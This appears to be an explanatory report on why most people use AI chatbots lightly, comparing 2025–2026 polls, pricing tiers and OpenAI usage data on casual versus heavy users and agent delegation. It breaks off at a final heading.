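# Why most people use AI lightly: usability, need and the gap between casual and heavy users

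## What does it mean to adopt AI, and when is use shallow?

Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. By July 2026, more than 900 million people used it each week and nearly half of US adults used some chatbot, most often to look up information, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. AI companies also sell systems that can write and test software or turn a folder of documents into a finished report, but far fewer people use AI this way. Comparing the possible reasons requires defined terms, a way to count users and use, and a standard for calling use shallow.

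### Models, chatbots and agents

A chatbot is a product built around a language model, with a box to type in and a running conversation. A language model is a program that has learned how to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in autumn 2026.

An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it carries out tasks of many steps itself, opening files, running programs and visiting websites. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are called coding agents because their makers first built them to write and run software. That name is now too narrow. OpenAI said the Codex version it released in February 2026 could do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Launches $100/Month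 ChatGPT Pro Plan for Heavy Codex Users*. Delegation means giving an AI a whole piece of work to finish. For example, instead of asking a chatbot for advice on sorting a year of receipts, someone can give the receipts to an agent and get back a spreadsheet.

Models write in tokens, fragments of text often shorter than a word. The number of tokens a model produces is a rough measure of how much work it has done. Users never read many of these tokens, because current models write intermediate text, known as reasoning, before giving an answer. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT, counts reasoning tokens under the name "thinking capabilities" and treats them as a sign of how demanding people's questions are.

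A person's token count can fall because the model became more efficient, even if the person's use hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reports that the new model beat its predecessor, o3, in the company's tests with 50 to 80 percent fewer output tokens. Message counts are no better once people use agents, since one message can start a job of any size. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* says a small script may use only a fraction of a customer's allowance, and a large project significantly more per message. The safest comparisons are between people who had the same plan in the same month.

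### The plans on sale

Companies sell access in steps, and the steps look much alike from one company to the next.

| Kind of plan | Examples and monthly price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | ChatGPT Free | Unlimited text chats with a small model, limited use of other tools |
| About $20 | ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro | Stronger models and regular use of agents |
| Higher tiers | ChatGPT Pro ($100, $200 or $500), Claude Max (from $100) | Much larger allowances, early or fuller access to the strongest models |
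| Employer accounts | ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, Claude Team | Similar tools, with the employer paying and setting permissions |

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and a button that makes it reason for longer (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Luna is the smallest model in its family (Engadget, *ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan, costs $8 a month. Anthropic's $20 plan includes Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for general office work. Free and paid plans overlap, though, as OpenAI's *Pricing* page from earlier in 2026 listed limited access to Codex for free users.

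OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?* describes the $20 plan as "for lighter use" and the $100 plan as "built for real projects". By OpenAI's own description, then, a person who pays for AI every month may still be a light user.

### The adoption funnel

Marketers describe the path from hearing of a product to using it fully as a funnel, because some people drop out at every stage. For AI a reasonable set of stages is: has heard of it, has tried it, uses it weekly, uses it daily, pays, uses reasoning and tools, delegates work to an agent. If *p*₁ is the share of all adults who pass the first stage, *p*₂ the share of those who go on to pass the second, and so on, then the share who reach stage *k* is

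*S*ₖ = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

The figures below are invented, to show how the multiplication works.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage who go on | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard of it | 95% | 95% |
| Has tried it | 70% | 67% |
| Uses it weekly | 60% | 40% |
| Uses it daily | 40% | 16% |
| Pays | 30% | 4.8% |
| Uses reasoning and tools | 70% | 3.4% |
| Delegates to an agent | 30% | 1.0% |

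At least three people in ten go on at every stage, but only one adult in a hundred reaches the end. Several moderate obstacles in a row can therefore explain why so few people delegate work to AI, without any single enormous one. If the later rates in the table held, telling every adult about AI would raise the final share by about a twentieth, whereas getting all daily users to pay would more than triple it. Those rates probably would not hold, because people who start paying only because of a discount are likely to be less keen than those who paid full price, and a smaller share of them would go on to use agents.

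The best-known figures on how many AI users pay are OpenAI's. Axios reports that the company has more than 50 million paying subscribers among its 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. Axios calls the number of people running agentic coding tools "a fraction of that fraction".

People also skip stages. A free user can press the button for longer reasoning without paying, and an employee with a company account never decides to pay. Some of those employees go no further. OpenAI reported that 14 percent of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month had never used reasoning. The formula is exact only if each stage counts only people who passed all the earlier ones, so a survey of all agent users can find more of them than the funnel implies.

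### Breadth and depth

The funnel counts people. It leaves out how much each of them does, which needs a second equation:

total use = number of users × average use per user

Breadth of adoption, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of people who use a tool at all. Depth of use, the intensive margin, is how often each user uses the tool, how many kinds of task they use it for, and how demanding those tasks are. Suppose three towns each have 1,000 adults, 500 of whom use AI.

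| Town | Users | Median user, tokens a week | Average user, tokens a week | Town's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 million |
| B | 500 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 million |
| C | 500 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50 million |

In town A, every user asks AI a few questions a week. Town B has 450 users who do the same and 50 who run agents, at 910,000 tokens each. In town C, every user does ten times as much as in town A. A pollster who asked only whether people use AI would find that half do in all three towns, although total use in B and C is ten times that in A. A company that looked only at its total traffic could not tell B from C. Growth in total use alone therefore doesn't show that typical use is deepening, because the total can grow very fast while the median user does the same as a year before.

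The 450 people in town B are casual users, who use a chatbot occasionally and mostly for questions and short tasks. The other 50 are heavy users, near the top of the distribution. Studies use different thresholds to separate these groups, so a figure for "heavy users" is hard to interpret unless the threshold is given.

### What older research suggests

The standard account of how new tools spread comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* was first published in 1962. *Planned Behavior Change* (Harder and Warner, 2009) summarizes the stages he described, in which a person learns of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then chooses whether to continue. Innovations spread fastest when people see a clear advantage over what they had before, when the innovation fits their experience, needs and values, and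 when it is simple, easy to try and visible in its results. Advantage and fit matter most. A free chatbot is very easy to try, so on this account it should spread quickly, but it is much less clear whether an agent fits into an ordinary person's week.

Rogers sorted people by when they adopt, from "innovators" to "laggards", which is little guide to what they do afterwards. In 2004 Shih and Venkatesh proposed sorting people by their use instead, and *Innovative Converged Service and Its Adoption, Use and Diffusion* (Motohashi, Lee and colleagues, 2012) applies their model to internet television. The model has two dimensions, the rate of use and the variety of use. Intense users are high on both and limited users are low on both. Specialized users do a few things often, and nonspecialized users do many things rarely. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every evening is a specialized user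 in this scheme. The scheme fits AI agents less well, because a person who hands over one long job a month would count as a limited user. For this reason, depth, as defined above, also includes how demanding the task is.

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) is the classic study of why people take up software. Davis asked 152 users of four programs how much they thought a program would improve their work (perceived usefulness) and how easy they thought it was to use (perceived ease of use). Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with current use, and ease had a correlation of 0.45. The correlations with the use people predicted in future were 0.85 and 0.59. Squaring the correlations for current use shows that usefulness alone can account for about 40 percent of the variation, and ease alone for about 20 percent. All of these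 measures are self-reported, and correlations do not establish what causes what. Davis also found signs that ease matters partly because people judge an awkward program to be less useful.

Skill is separate from either opinion. In 2001 the sociologist Eszter Hargittai watched 54 randomly chosen internet users from a New Jersey county look for five things online, including tax forms and a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion. All of them had internet access, and there was no time limit. *Second-Level Digital Divide*, published the following year, reports that half found all five, the fastest of them in two and a half minutes and the slowest in thirty. People who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks on average, while those with three to six years and those with seven or more both averaged 4.5, so most of the benefit of experience seems to have come early.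 But the newcomers were also more than ten years older on average, and with so small a sample it is hard to separate age from practice. Hargittai also raised the possibility, directly relevant to AI, that people who find a tool frustrating may use it less and so never get the practice that would make it easier.

### Shallow by what yardstick?

One way to judge whether someone's use of AI is shallow is to compare it with what the models can do. OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what models can do and what typical users do with them. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that frontier models could reliably finish tasks that take a human expert more than 30 minutes, up from about one minute in 2022, and models have moved well past that since. One problem with this standard is that a person who keeps the same habits becomes a shallower user every time a company releases a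 better model. It also ignores need, since someone with no software to write loses nothing by not using a coding agent. And OpenAI has an interest in concluding that people should use AI more, because it sells the tools.

Heavy users are a more grounded comparison, because what they do is possible with the same product. OpenAI found that the ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. As a rough comparison, the median participant in Hargittai's sample of 54 people browsed the web for 5 hours a week, while those around the 95th percentile browsed for 20 to 25 hours, four or five times as much. The sample is small, and hours and tokens measure different things, but it seems likely that a wide spread between typical and heavy users is normal for a general-purpose tool. If so, a large ratio is weak evidence that anything is holding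 the typical user back.

AI appears to have spread quickly compared with earlier technologies. ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users in under three years, faster than the internet did, according to the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. Electricity took far longer to reach everyone. In 1930, according to Axios, nearly 90 percent of American urban homes had it, but only about 10 percent of farms did. These figures measure only how widely a technology has spread. A house with a single lamp and a house full of appliances both count as electrified, so counting electrified houses doesn't show how long people took to go from one lamp to many appliances.

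### Four possible explanations

If use is shallow by one of these measures, one possible reason is that the tools are hard to use. In that case, we would expect people to drop out where setup is most awkward, and the same people with the same work to delegate more of it once a company makes the product simpler.

Another possible explanation is that casual users have weaker models. Someone who has only used a small free model could judge it fairly and still be wrong about AI in general. If this is the main cause, giving people a stronger model should change how they use AI, even if the rest of the product stays the same.

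People may also use AI lightly because they do not need or want to use it more. Many people have few long tasks to do at a computer, and some who have such tasks would rather do them themselves or do not trust an AI with them. If this is the explanation, how deeply people use AI should depend largely on their jobs and attitudes, and neither simpler tools nor better models would make much difference.

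Most people may use AI lightly because they have not yet had enough time to become skilled with it. If so, the same individuals should use AI for more tasks, and harder ones, as the months pass. A difference between old and new users would not be enough to show this, because the people who signed up first may have been keener from the start.

The same person can face several of these obstacles at once. Someone might try a small free model, word the request badly, get a poor answer and conclude that AI has nothing to offer them. If a pollster asked, that person would probably say they have no need for AI.

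## How many people use AI, and how often?

About half of US adults used AI chatbots in early 2026, and two polls put weekly use at 65 percent by May. Daily use is much less certain. Estimates from February and March 2026 range from 8 to 24 percent of adults, and pollsters disagree about whether daily use rose or fell afterward.

### Half of adults, by several definitions

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, one of the largest recent polls, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 49 percent use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because in 2024 the center asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The true rise is probably at least as large as it looks, since "ever used" also counts people who tried a chatbot once and stopped. ChatGPT was the most widely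 used chatbot, with 44 percent of adults using it, compared with 24 percent for Google's Gemini, 17 percent for Microsoft's Copilot and 6 percent for Claude. Among adults under 50, 57 percent use ChatGPT, while 28 percent of those aged 50 and over do.

Half of the 2,021 adults polled by the polling company Ipsos in the first week of March had used at least one AI service in the previous week, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). Ipsos conducted the poll for *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress.

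It is odd that these two results are the same, because more people should use chatbots at all than use one in a particular week. They probably match because Epoch's poll counted more things as AI. In the full results (Ipsos, 2026), 47 percent of the people who reported using Gemini had seen an AI summary above their Google search results, while only 39 percent had typed a question into Gemini itself (people could choose more than one answer). Most Copilot users had come across it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word. So some people Epoch counted as users would probably have told Pew Research Center that they don't use chatbots. Pew asked about search summaries separately, and 60 percent of adults said they read them.

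Other pollsters measured AI use differently. YouGov (2026) found in mid-February that 63 percent of Americans had used AI and 23 percent used it regularly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey, only 16 percent said they had never "used or interacted with" AI in the past month, wording that could cover a customer service line or a film recommendation. In the latest poll in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from November 2025, 38 percent of adults said they never used AI for personal activities. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) gives the US Census Bureau's results on household AI use from June 2025.

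| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Users | Most frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Uses chatbots | 49% | 24% (daily) |
| YouGov | Feb 2026 | Has used AI | 63% | 23% ("regularly") |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb–Mar 2026 | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 84% | 22% ("almost every day") |
| Ipsos, for Epoch AI | Mar 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% | 8% (6–7 days) |
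| NORC | Nov 2025 | Uses AI for personal activities | 62% | 21% (daily) |
| Census Bureau | June 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% | not asked |

The Census figure is easy to misread. USAFacts introduces it by saying that 57 percent of Americans have used AI tools, but the question was whether anyone in the household had. The difference can be large. If each of two adults in a home uses AI with probability *q*, independently of the other, the chance that at least one of them does is

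1 − (1 − *q*)²

For this to equal 57 percent, *q* has to be only about 34 percent. The real share of individuals was surely higher, since many adults live alone and people who live together tend to have similar habits. Two months later, NORC found that 58 percent of adults used AI at least occasionally. The Census question's two-month limit may have lowered its figure, and people don't always know what others in their household are doing. The survey is more useful for comparing groups. Reported use rose with income, from 40 percent of households making under $25,000 to 77 percent of those making $150,000 or more.

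### Is daily use 24 percent or 8 percent?

When Pew Research Center asked adults to describe their chatbot habits, 8 percent said they used chatbots about once a day, 12 percent several times a day and 4 percent almost constantly, so 24 percent used them at least daily. Less than two weeks later, Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week how many days they had used it.

| Days of use in the past week, March 2026 | Share of past-week users | Share of all adults |
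|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| One | 34% | 17% |
| Two to five | 49% | 25% |
| Six or seven | 16% | 8% |

Both polls have margins of error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain a threefold gap. Differences between the panels don't seem to be the main reason either. Four pollsters with different samples asked people to describe how often they use AI, and all four found between 21 and 24 percent in the top category, while the poll that asked for a number of days found 8 percent.

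Part of the gap probably comes from people who use AI at work. Someone who uses it Monday to Friday might well answer "about once a day", but a count of days puts that person in the two-to-five group. This would explain the whole gap only if about two-thirds of that group called themselves daily users, which seems like too many.

People may also describe a busy day when a pollster asks about a usual one. Ipsos asked users how much they had used AI on their heaviest day of use in the past week. Sixty-two percent had used it for one or two quick tasks, 32 percent had used it multiple times and 6 percent had used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily. The last two groups make up about 19 percent of all adults, close to the 16 percent who told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots several times a day or more.

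The 8 percent figure is probably the better estimate of how many adults used AI nearly every day in March 2026, because a count covering the past seven days leaves less room for interpretation. The 24 percent figure still indicates how many people think of AI as part of their daily routine. Recorded activity would be a better measure than either. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists a dataset of ChatGPT histories that 5,000 US panelists agreed to share. Because the dataset includes only people who used ChatGPT in 2026, it can show how often they came back but not what share of the population used ChatGPT.

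The choice of survey panel does affect estimates of how many people use AI. In Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025), an online poll from late November and early December 2025, 3,382 of 5,660 respondents (60 percent) had used AI in the past week. In an Ipsos poll three months later, the figure was 50 percent. A tenth of the country is very unlikely to have stopped using AI over the winter. Blue Rose Research conducted the first poll and weighted its results to represent registered voters. Ipsos recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which makes it less dependent on people who volunteer for online surveys.

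Careless answers also make estimates of uncommon behavior less reliable. The March poll's list of AI services included one that did not exist, "Clarity AI", and 1 percent of respondents said their employer or school paid for a subscription to it. Epoch AI removed 25 people from its analysis for claiming to use or subscribe to it. An error of 1 percentage point hardly affects an estimate that half of adults use AI, but could matter a lot for an estimate that 3 percent use a particular product.

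Surveys differ on how many adults use Claude. In three polls in March and April 2026, Epoch AI found that 3.0, 4.4 and 4.3 percent had used it in the past week. The upward trend was just statistically significant when tested alone, but would not have been after a correction for testing ten services at once. In mid-May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University survey of 1,505 adults, reported 9 percent. Claude use may have grown a lot in those weeks, but some of the difference is probably due to method, because the Elon figures are also much higher than Epoch's March figures for ChatGPT (43 percent against 31) and Gemini (38 against 21).

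### Did people use AI more as 2026 went on?

The evidence that AI use grew during 2025 is fairly clear. NORC found that between April and November, the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 to 38 percent, and the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent.

*Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026), from the polling company SSRS, reports that the share of US adults using AI weekly rose from 52 percent in February 2026 to 65 percent in May, or about 175.5 million people. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 78 percent of adults aged 18 to 34 had used an AI platform in the past week, compared with 51 percent of those aged 55 and over.

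Rainie and Anderson's Elon survey also found weekly use of 65 percent in May, up from 52 percent, but their 52 percent is from early 2025, a year before SSRS's. If both series are right, weekly use was flat for about a year and then rose by a quarter in three months, which is hard to reconcile with the steady growth NORC found during 2025. Epoch's 50 percent in March supports SSRS's starting point, so the Elon survey may produce higher figures in general, in which case its 65 percent would be somewhat high too. The evidence that well over half of adults used AI weekly by the summer is stronger than the evidence that 36 million of them started within three months.

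Frequent use seems to have grown even faster. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* compares two polls that Epoch ran with Ipsos, and reports that the share of US adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. Both polls must have distinguished six days from five to use this threshold, so they appear to be comparable on this question. A change in the surrounding questions could still have had some effect, but is unlikely to have more than doubled the result.

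The results of Epoch's next poll, on 9–11 October, are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It asked 2,015 adults about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and its highest answer was "5 or more days". Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that such changes may affect how people report their use. The new top category includes people who use AI every working day but not at weekends, so it would be larger than the old one even if nobody had changed their habits. The October poll is the first in a monthly series with fixed core questions, which should make later changes much easier to measure.

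The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the opposite trend. Between February–March and June–July 2026, the share of adults who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. The result is more credible because 1,241 of the roughly 1,300 people in each round were the same. The margin of error on the fall in near-daily use is about four points, using the center's adjustment for weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

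Several things could explain why the same people reported less use while other pollsters found more. One is the season, since daily use fell most among adults under 30, from 25 to 14 percent, and many of them would have been away from college. But the survey included only about 220 people that young, and Epoch found its large increase in August. People may also have narrowed their idea of what counts as "interacting with AI" as chatbots became familiar. Finally, a few people may have become less willing to say that they use AI as public opinion turned against some parts of the industry. Opposition to new data centers in respondents' own areas, for example, rose from 49 to 61 percent.

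People's answers to this question are not very stable. The correlation between their spring and summer answers was 0.66. Some of the difference must be real change, but some probably comes from people switching between "many times" and "almost every day" when their habits were the same. The center counts people who gave either answer as "heavy users", who made up 38 percent of adults in the spring and 34 percent in the summer.

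On balance, AI use probably grew during 2026. The polls that asked about named products or a specific week all show increases, as does a question about using AI to write. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who do so at least once a week rose from 12 to 17 percent in a year, while the share who never do fell from 60 to 51 percent.

### Did frequency grow as fast as the number of users?

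None of these polls measured hours, but the number of days people use AI gives some idea of how heavily they use it. NORC's figures show that between April and November 2025, the number of people using AI at least occasionally grew by about a quarter and the number of daily users grew by half, so daily users went from 29 to 34 percent of all users. The change in 2026 looks larger. In March, 16 percent of weekly users used AI on at least six days. If about 65 percent of adults were still weekly users in August, Epoch's 19 percent of adults would be 29 percent of weekly users. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two pollsters. The Annenberg survey again differs, with the most frequent users falling from about 26 to 20 percent of all users.

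So the average user was probably using AI on more days, even as millions of new users joined. But a day of use can be very light. The table of days for March implies that the average weekly user used AI on between 2.3 and 3.9 days, and most users did only one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Someone who goes from asking three questions a week to seven has more than doubled their use without giving AI a long task.

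### Faster than the computer and the internet

AI reached about half of adults much faster than computers and the internet reached half of US homes. According to the Census Bureau, about 8 percent of US households had a computer in 1984, three years after IBM introduced its PC, and the share did not pass half until 2000. Home internet access rose from 18 percent of households in 1997 to about half in 2001. In February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT came out, 44 percent of adults were using it.

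ChatGPT's early growth is often compared with that of consumer electronics, but these comparisons set household figures against individual ones. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* acknowledges this and argues that the two measures are similar enough for its purpose. It estimates that 10 percent of the US population used ChatGPT weekly a little under two years after its release, and 30 percent about six months later. The 30 percent estimate looks high, because Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 34 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT. Nearly everyone who had tried it would have had to use it weekly. Epoch's estimate that 7.4 percent of the population used it daily in March 2025 is more plausible.

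Cost is a more important difference. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to pay a large sum for one and find room for it. ChatGPT is free and runs on phones and computers people already own, so trying it takes a minute or two. Its rapid adoption is therefore good evidence that people were curious and could get it easily, but much weaker evidence of how useful they found it. Families that had paid for a computer also had a strong reason to keep using it, which people trying a free chatbot don't have.

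### Most users are outside the United States

Surveys suggest that about one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide is an American adult. Epoch found in March that 31 percent of US adults use ChatGPT in a given week, and Elon University found in May that 43 percent do. SSRS's figures imply a US adult population of about 270 million, so those shares amount to between 84 and 116 million people.

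New users also increasingly come from outside high-income countries. By mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, 30 percent of internet users in high-income countries were already using ChatGPT every week, which left less room for growth there. International surveys do not yet reflect this shift. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* covers nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Australia, Argentina, Norway, Denmark and Finland. All except Argentina are rich, and the report does not cover India, where ChatGPT has been growing quickly. American polls are a reasonable way to study how Americans use AI, but they are a poor guide to the typical ChatGPT user.

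ChatGPT is also less dominant than it was. Between August and November 2025, Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30 percent, while ChatGPT's grew by 5 percent. Many people use more than one chatbot. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson found that 22 percent of US adults had used two in the past week and 19 percent had used three or more. Adding up companies' announced user numbers would therefore count many people more than once.

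### From 900 million users to 5 million

OpenAI's totals give a rough picture of the adoption funnel. The counts for weekly users and subscribers come from a July 2026 Axios report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had about 5 million weekly users in mid-2026.

| Group | Size in mid-2026 | Share of weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | more than 900 million | 100% |
| Paying subscribers | more than 50 million | about 6% |
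| Weekly Codex users | about 5 million | about 0.6% |

The exact number of weekly users has little effect on the shares, which would be 5 and 0.5 percent with a billion users. The Codex count matters more because Codex was growing much faster than ChatGPT, so a mid-year figure soon goes out of date.

People can also use Codex from a free account or an employer's, so the table doesn't show that one subscriber in ten goes on to use an agent. The subscriber count includes everyone who is paying, even if they don't open ChatGPT that week, while most weekly Codex counts miss someone who gives it one long job a month. The table also leaves out other agents, including those inside ChatGPT and all of Anthropic's.

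The worldwide rate also combines very different countries. In the United States, 4 percent of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves in March 2026, according to Ipsos, and another 3 percent had a subscription through an employer or school. Since 31 percent had used ChatGPT in the past week, about one American user in eight was paying for it personally, more than twice the worldwide rate. These answers need some caution, because among the 165 people with a paid ChatGPT subscription, 25 percent said it was Pro, the most expensive individual plan, and 30 percent did not know which plan they had.

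Polls also find far more agent users than the funnel does. In the same survey, 9 percent of people who had used AI in the past week said they had at some point used a system that "autonomously completed tasks". That is between 4 and 5 percent of US adults, or about 12 million people, more than double the number using Codex each week worldwide a few months later. Much of the difference is because the survey counted people who had ever used any agent, while the Codex figure counts weekly users of one product. Some of it is probably confusion about the word "agent". By May, 20 percent of the AI users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they had built their own custom AI agent, as did 36 percent of those under 30. It seems unlikely that so many had built an agent when, two months earlier, only 9 percent said they had ever used one. Many of them may have meant a chatbot with saved instructions,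 which answers questions in a particular style but does not carry out work by itself.

The true share of ChatGPT users who delegated work to an agent of any kind each week in mid-2026 was therefore probably higher than 0.6 percent, and it was certainly higher in the United States than worldwide. But even if the Codex count missed nine out of ten agent users, about 94 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users still didn't use an agent.

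## How do casual and heavy users of the same chatbot differ?

Most ChatGPT users ask it questions, get advice and have it write short pieces of text. Heavy users do many of the same things, but more often and with longer, more demanding requests. OpenAI puts the gap between a heavy and a typical subscriber on the same plan at seven to one, but this figure is easy to misread.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

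OpenAI publishes figures on everyday use in a dataset called Signals. Version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, covers a million messages from each month between July 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) includes only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which people generally hold themselves. A language model labels each message, for example as "translation" or "cooking and recipes", and no human reads them. OpenAI groups the 23 labels into seven topics.

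*Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports a large change in the mix of topics. Writing fell from 34.1 to 21.4 percent of messages, and technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and fitness tips, rose from 26.1 to 28.1 percent and has been the largest topic since March 2025. Requests involving images and other media rose from 2.0 to 8.8 percent. The share of messages related to work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent.

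The model has to infer from the conversation whether a message is part of someone's job. OpenAI's instructions to it give rewriting a complaint to a human resources department as an example of work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. Many real messages, such as a question about a spreadsheet, must be harder to classify.

People on cheaper plans use ChatGPT less for work. Rijo reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) that about a quarter of messages on the Free plan were work-related in September 2026, compared with 42.4 percent on Go, the $8 plan. People who already have work for ChatGPT are probably more willing to pay, so the difference doesn't show that paying leads people to use it for work.

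Even at work, Americans often want advice from ChatGPT more than a finished product. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions is the most common work activity they bring to it, at 21.6 percent of work messages. Requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 percent of work messages in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7 percent.

Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found a similar pattern without relying on OpenAI's data. For the project, 65,689 US adults shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, ahead of work, and was the main topic of 10.2 percent of conversations. People asked a question in four out of five of those health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6 percent.

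### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI also sorts messages into three classes by what the person wants, because the topic alone doesn't show how much of a job they are handing over. Someone can ask about a contract, for example, or have ChatGPT draft one. The shares below are for mid-2025, come from Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*, and add up to 101% because of rounding.

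| Class | What the person wants | Example | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Information or advice | How to make a budget for the quarter | 52% |
| Doing | A piece of output or a completed task | Making an email more formal | 35% |
| Expressing | Neither | A remark about a bad day | 14% |

"Doing" covers much more than delegation. A request to reword one sentence counts the same as a request to draft a long report, so users hand over a substantial piece of work in far fewer than 35 percent of messages.

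*From asking to doing* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" (giving it tasks) at work as outside it. Outside work, "asking" (giving it questions) remains the largest class. The title suggests that people are increasingly moving from asking to doing, but the main figure behind that claim compares use at work with use elsewhere, not earlier use with later use. Since work has become a smaller share of messages, this pattern would tend to make doing less common overall.

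A rough estimate for September 2026 is possible. In the study OpenAI published in 2025, doing made up 56 percent of work messages, according to the United Nations University (UNU). If that still held, doing would be less than 28 percent of other messages. With work at 32.2 percent of the total, the overall share would be at most

0.322 × 56% + 0.678 × 28% ≈ 37%

That is about the same as in mid-2025, and lower than the 40 percent that the 2025 study found over its whole period.

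Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), outside researchers who applied the same classes to complete ChatGPT histories, also found no growth in doing. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, they paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Asking declined modestly and doing stayed about the same, while expressing rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth of conversations. The change was not only due to new users, since doing fell by 3 percentage points among 449 people with long histories between their first three active months and their last three.

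These people are not typical of their countries, because the researchers recruited them through a website for paid online tasks and two-thirds were men. The classes also overlap. One of the researchers read 400 expressive conversations and found that nearly all included a request. In one, a person listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Some of the growth in expressing may therefore come from people giving ChatGPT more background with their questions, which is arguably a deeper way of using it.

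### A smaller share of a much larger total

An activity's share of messages can fall even as the number of messages about it rises. ChatGPT users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later, according to the French AI school aivancity. Multiplying these totals by the shares in Signals shows roughly how the number of each kind of message changed.

| Kind of message | Messages a day, mid-2024 | Messages a day, September 2026 shares of mid-2025 traffic |
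|---|---|---|
| Writing | 150 million | 560 million |
| Practical guidance | 120 million | 730 million |
| Technical help | 60 million | 120 million |
| Images and other media | 9 million | 230 million |
| Work-related, on any topic | 230 million | 840 million |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too low, because traffic has kept growing. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that sessions across six chatbots grew 37 percent in the year to September 2026. Even without that growth, work-related messages would have more than tripled and technical ones doubled. The work-related share of messages fell because other uses grew faster.

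Signals also misses some work use because it leaves out employer accounts and Codex. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. The dataset also excludes people who do not let OpenAI train models on their conversations. People who handle confidential documents seem especially likely to make that choice, so work may be further underrepresented.

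However, Codex is unlikely to explain most of the fall in technical help. In the 2025 study, technical help was already down to 5 percent of messages by the middle of that year, when Codex was only weeks old. Programmers may have moved to other companies' coding tools by then, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users who do not program. Its users have also changed in other ways. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3 to 30.6 percent, while the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2 to 51.8 percent.

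Comparing Signals with OpenAI's older figures in much more detail than this is risky, because OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. Within version 3.0, the work share fell. But the 2025 study put non-work messages at more than 70 percent by June 2025, and version 3.0 puts them at 67.8 percent in September 2026, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that work use had recovered. OpenAI also adds small random errors to protect privacy, but these matter mainly for small groups, such as one topic in one state.

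### About one conversation a week

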